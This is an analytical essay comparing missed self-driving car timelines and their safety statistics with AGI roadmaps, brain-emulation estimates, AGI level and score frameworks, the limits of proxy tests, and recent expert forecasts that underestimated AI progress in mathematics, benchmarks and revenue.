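The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, held its first race for driverless vehicles on 13 March 2004. It offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. The best covered 7.5 miles, about 5% of the course (DARPA, 2014). In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won at an average of 19 miles per hour. For the 2007 race, DARPA built a mock city in which vehicles had to merge, pass, park and negotiate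 intersections among driverless and human-driven cars. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course.

These were good milestones because DARPA set the pass mark beforehand and anyone could see who had finished. But they tested very little driving. The 2007 course was only about 60 miles long, and two of the robots still bumped sides at low speed, according to DARPA's archived account. Human drivers average one reported crash every 526,000 miles, calculated from a figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock.

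Congress had already called for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. After the 2005 race, Science News Explores' *Robots on the Road, Again* reported that the technology was getting closer to meeting that requirement, but the army missed it by a wide margin.

### What companies promised

Google hired several of the leading racers and started a self-driving project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016. Carmakers and ride-hailing firms soon announced their own plans.

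| Who and when | Promise | Due | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Invited riders near Phoenix, with Waymo staff in the car |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Driver assistance, and no such trip |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless ride-hailing in dense cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers |
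| Nissan, 2013 | Affordable self-driving in several models | 2020 | Driver assistance on motorways |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | No robotaxis, and a supervised system on trial with selected customers |
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels or pedals, in high volume | 2021 | A small service in Miami with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Small pilot schemes |
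| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in two areas, with Tesla staff in the cars |

General Motors gave its date to investors, as Musk did in 2019 and 2025, so both had a reason to sound confident. Ford described its date as an intention, which makes it a target rather than a forecast.

The companies missed their promised dates by very different amounts. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in about 50 square miles of suburbs near Phoenix, roughly three years later than Brin had promised. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. Ford had closed its self-driving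 venture in 2022, saying that profitable self-driving at scale was still a long way off.

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Fourteen months later, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the employees seemed to be gone. By December 2026 Tesla was operating more than 1,000 robotaxis, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). That is about 0.1% of the number Musk had expected six years earlier.

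### From a demonstration to a service

Thirteen years passed between the race in the mock city and Waymo's first driverless service for the general public. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but not that it can do it almost every time, as a service must. A car that completes 99% of its trips without a serious mistake will very probably get through a filmed demonstration. But Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, and with a 99% success rate, about 510 would go wrong every day. Engineers would have to make failures about 500 times rarer to get down to one a day.

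Progress also tends to slow as the car improves, because engineers learn from failures and have fewer to study. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would produce ten failures a day if the software failed once every 1,000 miles, but only one every three years or so if it failed once every 10 million miles. Simulators help, but mainly with situations that somebody has already recorded or imagined. A planner who extrapolated from the early years, when failures were common and easy to fix, would have predicted too early a date.

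AGI developers face the same gap in some kinds of work and a smaller one in others. A car can't retry a junction after a collision, but a programmer can run a test, throw away bad code and ask an AI system to try again, so a system that fails one time in ten may already be worth paying for.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Deaths are the hardest failures to measure because they are so rare. American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the federal road safety regulator. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, r, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so

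n ≈ 3 ÷ r = 3 ÷ 0.0000000102 ≈ 294 million miles.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a fleet drives 294 million miles without a death, its owner can say with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the national one. If there is one death, the fleet needs about 465 million miles to support the same claim. Estimating the rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, assuming the fleet's rate matched that of human drivers in 2013.

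At that rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires 275 million miles of driving without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven themselves only about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

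A safety researcher replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that the calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a self-driving car on the road without other grounds for confidence, and each safe mile adds to those grounds. One of Waymo's grounds was a simulation of fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

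Companies can also start by measuring more common accidents. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its areas have 3.77 crashes with injuries per million miles and 0.21 with serious injuries or deaths. By the rule of three, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars match the first rate, and about 14 million without a serious one to show that they match the second. The evidence on deaths comes last, and most of it can come only from running the service. Waymo's cars now drive over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 294 million in about 17 months.

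### Why the SAE levels made a poor timeline

In 2014 the engineering society SAE International published a scale of driving automation with six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the person must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and may require the person to take over. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions, but never needs anyone to take over. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere that a person could.

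The levels classify who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives or how much of the world it can handle, but companies and journalists often treated them as steps towards full self-driving and attached a year to each. SAE warns in its standard that a higher level is not necessarily better. A driverless shuttle on a single fixed route is at Level 4, and so is Waymo's entire service. Waymo's expansion from a few suburbs to 14 cities didn't change its level. Tesla could make its supervised software a hundred times more reliable and remain at Level 2, as long as the driver still had to watch the road.

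Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source Level 4 system in simulation and on a track in Michigan for *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The system had six of the 14 driving skills they checked and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

Developers don't have to reach the SAE levels in order. Google tried something close to Level 3 and found that its employees stopped paying attention once the car was driving, so it skipped to developing Level 4. Distance between failures, size of the service area and cost per ride would have been better measures of progress than the levels. Some AGI researchers have nevertheless proposed numbered levels for AGI, partly modelled on SAE's.

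### The position in late 2026

Waymo's service reached its fourteenth city in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The company does not publish its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, a record for the state. The same data show that nearly half of Waymo's miles there are driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Even a dependable service may therefore struggle to make money.

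By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. For serious injuries or deaths, that means about three crashes instead of 58. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it relies on legally required crash reports, and outsiders can download the data. Waymo's researchers had found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 80%, after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

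An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was somewhat less favourable. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had only recently started driving in Austin when the study period ended, so the Austin figure is based on few miles.

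Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for one. Its cars must have driven more than 294 million miles by now, but the rule of three would apply only if nobody had died. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo was not to blame, but the national death rate counts deaths regardless of fault. That rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is only a rough comparison for cars that mostly drive on city streets.

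Tesla has published much less. In July 2026 it reported 380,000 miles without a supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo's figures for human drivers in Austin imply about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, so an average human driver would have about a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Tesla's record at that point was therefore weak evidence of safety, even if "notable" included every injury.

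Tesla announced a million unsupervised miles in early September and 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether the larger figure includes supervised driving. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's in one week in October, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationwide.

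China has large services too. Baidu, the biggest operator, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week by October. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless cars. Chinese operators publish far less about crashes than Waymo does, so their safety is hard to compare.

### Late or never

General Motors and Ford promised ride-hailing in limited areas by dates that proved several years too early for the technology. Both companies gave up without keeping their promises. Waymo now runs roughly the service they described, though its cars still have steering wheels, so people who concluded from those failures that driverless taxis would never work were also wrong.

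Musk's 2019 promise was much broader. He expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis, and a company fleet of about 1,000 falls far short of that. Nissan also meant cars that people would buy. Brin's promise has come true for people who live where Waymo operates. The areas Herger lists for 12 of Waymo's markets total about 1,500 square miles, and in October Waymo announced nearly 250 more (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Together, these areas cover about 0.05% of the country's land but contain a much larger share of its population.

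Limiting the service area helped make Waymo's service possible. Its cars keep to roads the company has already mapped, and they can get advice from a human agent in confusing situations. Waymo also opens each city in stages. In Dallas it admitted riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and everyone else in August, and it planned to test on freeways without a driver before taking passengers on them, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Each stage has to go well before the next begins, and a problem in one city need not delay the others.

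The cities on the list don't represent every kind of driving. Waymo's safety comparison covers surface streets in places with hardly any snow, and Waymo opened in Denver, where snow is common, only in September. There is still no reliable date for a car that can drive anywhere a person can, which is what many people understood "self-driving" to mean in 2012.

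## Roadmaps and milestones proposed by AGI researchers

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to draw up a roadmap for their field. They had no clear starting point and, unlike companies planning driverless taxis, no agreed target. Their roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), describes tests that a general AI should pass, but gives no dates and no route from one test to the next.

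### A map without a route

Adams and colleagues took their target from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay, and that researchers should aim for one system that could learn any of thousands of jobs. The starting point was harder to choose because each research group began from a different place. The team settled on human development from birth to adulthood, and charted their tests by roughly how mature a person would have to be to pass them.

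They also listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, planning and social interaction, but decided not to put these in order. Any order would have favoured one approach over others. Researchers in robotics and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) often expected perception and movement to come before language and reasoning, while those who relied on logic tended to start with language and reasoning.

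This caution was justified, because AI has not developed in the order that children do. Children recognise objects years before they learn algebra, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and fewer than half marks for visual processing.

The proposed tests included learning video games that the developers had never seen, taking part in preschool, passing primary school reading tests, and retelling a film in words. In another test, the system would join a real high school class as a character on a screen. It would have to keep up with the lessons, and its classmates would rate how well it got on with them.

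AI can now do most of the text-based parts. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing in 2025. AI systems have since proved a long-standing conjecture about quantum computers, one of the results Genewein and colleagues list, so high school mathematics is easy for them. Language models also easily answer questions like this sample from the preschool test: if Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, where does Sam think it is?

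However, nobody seems to have run the rest of the school test for a whole school year. Adams and colleagues expected that hidden human helpers might have to recognise speech for the system so that researchers could work on the higher abilities. Speech recognition turned out to be one of the easier parts, and GPT-5 also had full marks for that. But in 2025 it lacked a way to store what it had learned from one day to the next, which every student needs.

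The best-known test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The robot has to knock, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robots, find the kitchen, use whatever equipment is there, and serve the coffee in another room. It may ask questions but not receive physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week's practice. It is unclear how close AI is to passing, because no trial of a robot under these rules seems to have been published and Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts.

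The paper sets no pass mark for the video game and preschool scenarios, so nobody can say whether a system has met them. Adams and colleagues knew that each task still needed a measure of performance, and until someone supplies one, these scenarios are only ideas for milestones.

They did suggest how to interpret overall results. A system that performed well on tasks covering 25% of the areas of competence would show interesting progress, 50% would be very substantial progress, and at 90% its creators could claim to have almost reached AGI. These percentages don't measure how much work remains.

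### Brain emulation: dates that depend on biology

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave a different date for each possible answer to a scientific question. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They thought it was a better-defined goal than AI, partly because it requires little understanding of how a brain produces intelligence. Engineers would need to know what the parts are, how they connect and how each responds to signals.

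The open question was how much detail the model must include. It might be enough to represent which neurons are connected, how strongly, and when they fire. But the model might also have to include the electrical currents within each neuron, the chemistry, or even single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom set out 11 levels of detail. For most of them, they estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain in real time, and when a computer that powerful would cost $1 million.

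At the electrical level, for example, they divided the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments, each requiring about 1,000 calculations at each of 10,000 steps per second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² calculations per second.

| Detail the model needs | Calculations per second | Date on the faster trend | Date on the slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections and firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical currents within neurons | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
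| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The computing power a dollar bought grew tenfold every 3.7 years on the faster trend, taken from supercomputers, and every 6.4 years on the slower trend, for ordinary computers. The electrical level needs 10,000 times as much computation as the level above it in the table, which adds 14 years on the faster trend and 26 on the slower. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million would make every date 11 years earlier on the faster trend and 19 years earlier on the slower.

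Progress has since been closer to the slower trend. Genewein and colleagues use a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year, which implies a tenfold gain about every 5.7 years. The dates based on the faster trend were therefore probably too early, even for the computers alone. A project would also have to scan a whole brain and work out from preserved tissue how each connection behaves, so every date in the table is the earliest possible one.

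These timelines are conditional, like the fusion plan of 1976, but their main condition is a fact about brains that research can discover. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating small nervous systems at several levels of detail to find the coarsest that still works. Most participants at their 2007 workshop expected the level needed to lie between the first row of the table and slightly more detail than the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical level was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, though on the slower trend that would take a budget of about $1 billion.

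*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) set milestones that ran from a roundworm with 302 neurons through an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal to a human. It proposed a particularly good test for the insect or snail: train the animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. The roadmap found no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation at the time.

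Eighteen years later, nobody has emulated an insect. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes substantial progress in recording, mapping and simulating nervous systems, including worm models that reproduce specific behaviours. But no method can yet record every firing of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In September 2026 Google and its partners completed a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. People were soon posting videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined the simulations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that nobody had uploaded a fly. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber was trained on a single piece of music, could not play others and made little use of what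 it saw.

### Levels and scores

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a scale published in 2023, separately rates how well a system performs compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow. A "Competent" system does at least as well as half of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at least as well as 90% of them. DeepMind's researchers placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the next level, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

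Unlike the SAE levels for cars, this scale measures how well a system does its job. But Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that it leaves open which tasks count and how to choose a fair sample of them. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to address this by dividing intelligence into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, learning and reasoning. It suggests that a system with a serious weakness in any of them would probably fail at some tasks that most people can do. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, summarises the proposed procedure. Evaluators give the system and people the same questions, which are held back from developers, and report how the system compares with the human range on each faculty. Many of the tests did not yet exist when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and DeepMind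 launched a competition to create them.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already published scores. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Their scores cover ten domains from a widely used theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points out of 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
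| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Extrapolating from these totals is not a reliable way to predict a completion date. The score rose 30 points in about two and a half years, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But three domains did not improve at all, and if they never do, the total cannot exceed 77. The date depends on when someone solves the problem of memory, and the earlier gains in mathematics provide no evidence about that. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5, so its scores describe AI in 2025 rather than now.

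Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, asking whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. A total calculated that way would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which would hide a great deal of progress.

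The frameworks disagree more deeply about workarounds. A model without lasting memory can still keep notes or reread a long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "contortions", and argued in 2025 that long records would fail on tasks lasting days or weeks. The translation of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks suggests that workarounds can do more than they expected, although in programming the code itself preserves much of the work. DeepMind's framework considers what a system can accomplish, regardless of how, so an AI agent that kept excellent notes might do well on memory by DeepMind's standard and poorly by that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

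### One system, several verdicts

GPT-4 shows how much the definition matters.

| Standard | Verdict on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI | Already a form of AGI |
| "Levels of AGI" | "Emerging AGI", one level below what most people mean by the term |
| The ten-domain score | 27% of the way |
| $100 billion in profit, reportedly agreed by OpenAI and Microsoft | Not AGI |

Fletcher and Khan describe the court case and the profit threshold, which is more a contract term than a measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Opinions on newer models also differ. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing Claude's skill at coding.

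Aguilera Briones examined the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain definition, and a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, who equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills. The best entry in a 2025 competition based on Chollet's idea solved 24% of a set of puzzles that people find easy. The claim could not be judged under definitions based on economic value, because they require evidence that AI is replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other people might classify some of the definitions differently.

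Much of the disagreement comes from unstated details. "Better than people at most tasks" could refer to average people or experts, and to tasks that take a minute or a year. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about AI won't settle the disagreement, since the definitions measure different things. That is true while systems meet some definitions but not others. Once a system met all of them, people would disagree only about when AGI had arrived, though their answers might still be years apart.

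### When a test is easier than the ability

All these scales rely on proxies, which are tests that stand in for something harder to measure. Chess was the most famous proxy, and Deep Blue won at it without any wider intelligence. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, but no law firm could have relied on it as a lawyer, because it could not remember a client from one conversation to the next and scored zero for avoiding invented facts.

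The bar exam works reasonably well for humans because people who have one ability tend to have others. Someone who passes after years of law school can almost certainly also remember a client and ask for a missing document, so examiners don't need to test those skills separately. A language model has read far more legal text than any student but may have few of these other abilities. Exam questions also contain all the necessary facts, whereas clients often leave some out.

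Some milestones can be met in unintended ways. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, published in 1984, was credited to a computer program called Racter. Anyone waiting for the first book by a computer could have declared the milestone reached, but the text was mostly surreal fragments, and people were interested in it because a program was credited as its author.

Lifelike behaviour can mislead researchers in brain emulation too. As a warning about this, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically even though worms have no legs, and the paper calls the result "biologically meaningless". Sandberg and Bostrom's test would be much harder to pass this way, because the emulation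 must reproduce what one particular animal had learned.

Using real jobs as the test avoids some of these problems but creates another. Suppose AI can do 60 of the 100 jobs advertised on a freelance website. Customers start giving those 60 to AI directly and advertise only the other 40. A better model that can do 20 of the 40 then scores 50%, down from 60%, even though AI has improved. Evaluators could keep using the original 100 jobs, but the solutions would eventually end up in the models' training data.

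Proxies can also be harder to achieve than the ability that matters. AI could do most office work, and change the economy enormously, before any robot could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Tests are still useful if they are varied and hard to game. Suppose a system without general ability has a 50% chance of passing any one test by a shortcut. If the shortcuts are independent, its chance of passing five tests is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if one shortcut works on all five, such as having seen the answers, the chance is still 50%. Five written exams in different subjects may therefore provide little more evidence than one, while a written exam, an unfamiliar game and a household chore together provide much more.

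Researchers have tried to stop developers from passing these tests through shortcuts. Adams and colleagues worried that a developer might bundle dozens of narrow programs, one for each task, so they wanted broad families of tasks that could use any house or textbook, chosen afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rephrasing questions and adding similar new ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

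Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. Early AI researchers had equally plausible reasons for trusting chess as a test. A robot trained on recordings from 100,000 kitchens might make coffee anywhere and still be unable to change a bed. It would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence if a single system made the coffee, kept up with a school class for a year and learned games its developers had never seen. Failures on a varied set of tests are also useful, because developers can see what to work on. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, a specific problem they could address whether or not they accepted its overall score of 57% as a measure of progress towards AGI.

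## Recent expert forecasts that AI overtook

Simon, Good and most other early forecasters expected human-level AI too soon. Since about 2021, careful forecasters have more often expected advances in AI later than they came. Their errors are easier to see because many of these forecasters predict scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and learn the results within a year or two.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including his own. He concluded that AI researchers, the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) had nearly all expected slower progress than actually occurred. Most of his figures match the original surveys, but a few need correcting.

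### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes surveys conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The last survey had 1,580 respondents. In December 2024, their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, Todd reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and people had solved only one of them by the time of the survey.

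In September 2026 AI seems to have solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came after 21 months, when the researchers had expected it to take about 29 years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

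A few people expected something like this. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about 20 months later. In July 2025, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

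The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting project, asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Because of this rule, some forecasters who gave AI almost no chance will still score well. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave a 2% chance for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median forecasts of experts (20.4%) and superforecasters (20.5%).

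Todd calls his own estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". It was much too low as a forecast of what AI would do, but probably too high under LEAP's rules, because the institute can't accept a solution from September 2026 until late 2028.

### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started an expert panel called LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute pays all participants and gives prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

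One of the first questions was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days to solve. Panel members predicted the best AI score on its three easier tiers. They gave a range as well as a median, so the actual score can be compared with what they considered likely.

| End of | Public's median | Experts' median | Score the median expert gave a 25% chance of exceeding | Best actual score |
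|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 50% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The forecast for 2025 was low but not unreasonable, because the result fell just inside the experts' range. The forecasts for later years were much worse. The median expert gave AI only a one-in-four chance of beating a certain score by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years before then.

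Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, says he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. But the panel's questions covered 2025, 2027 and 2030, and 32% is close to the expert median for 2025. He may therefore have misdated his forecast, in which case his error was smaller than he says.

Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.

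GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 problems, so its score of 33% means five correct answers. According to a comment on the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two problems that no model had solved before. The experts were too pessimistic by either count, but the jump in the best score exaggerates how much AI had improved.

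Company revenue, which can't be inflated by training on test questions as benchmark scores can, also grew faster than predicted. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an even larger miss: the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

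Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued. He also thinks he should have allowed more for a further speed-up.

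His other mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. A rise from 2% to 4% looks much smaller than a rise from 10% to 20%, but both are doublings, and they may take about the same time when AI improves steadily. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they can't keep doubling. They tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top.

FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale matters. The best score rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, or about 2 percentage points a month. On a straight line, it would have reached 55% in September 2026, 13 months later.

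For the simplest S-curve, the quantity to extrapolate is the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p).

A score of 1.03% gives odds of 0.0104, and 29% gives 0.408. The odds therefore grew about 39-fold in 14 months, or by about 30% a month. Another 13 months at that rate gives

0.408 × 1.30¹³ ≈ 12.4,

which corresponds to a score of about 92%. The actual score was 94%.

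This agreement is partly luck. The same curve gives 54% for the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, so anyone using it would have looked too optimistic for a while. People can also misjudge where they are on an S-curve. Some LEAP forecasters argued that FrontierMath scores would rise faster as they approached 50%. Others thought the fastest progress was over and scores would soon level off, although AI had solved only about a fifth of the problems. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, some people expected scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to climb quickly to the ceiling. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%.

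Misreading the scale can't fully explain the panel's error. LEAP told its members that the best FrontierMath score in April 2025 was 19%. A straight line from June 2024 through that score reaches about 77% by the end of 2027, but the median expert predicted 55%. The experts must have expected progress to slow, which fits Todd's account of a fast trend that people did not trust.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

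Todd ranks the experts ahead of both the superforecasters and the public. The panel's results clearly support him about the public, which gave lower forecasts than the experts on most questions. But Murphy and colleagues found that the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with the experts expecting slightly more progress where they differed. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters were sometimes more optimistic than the experts.

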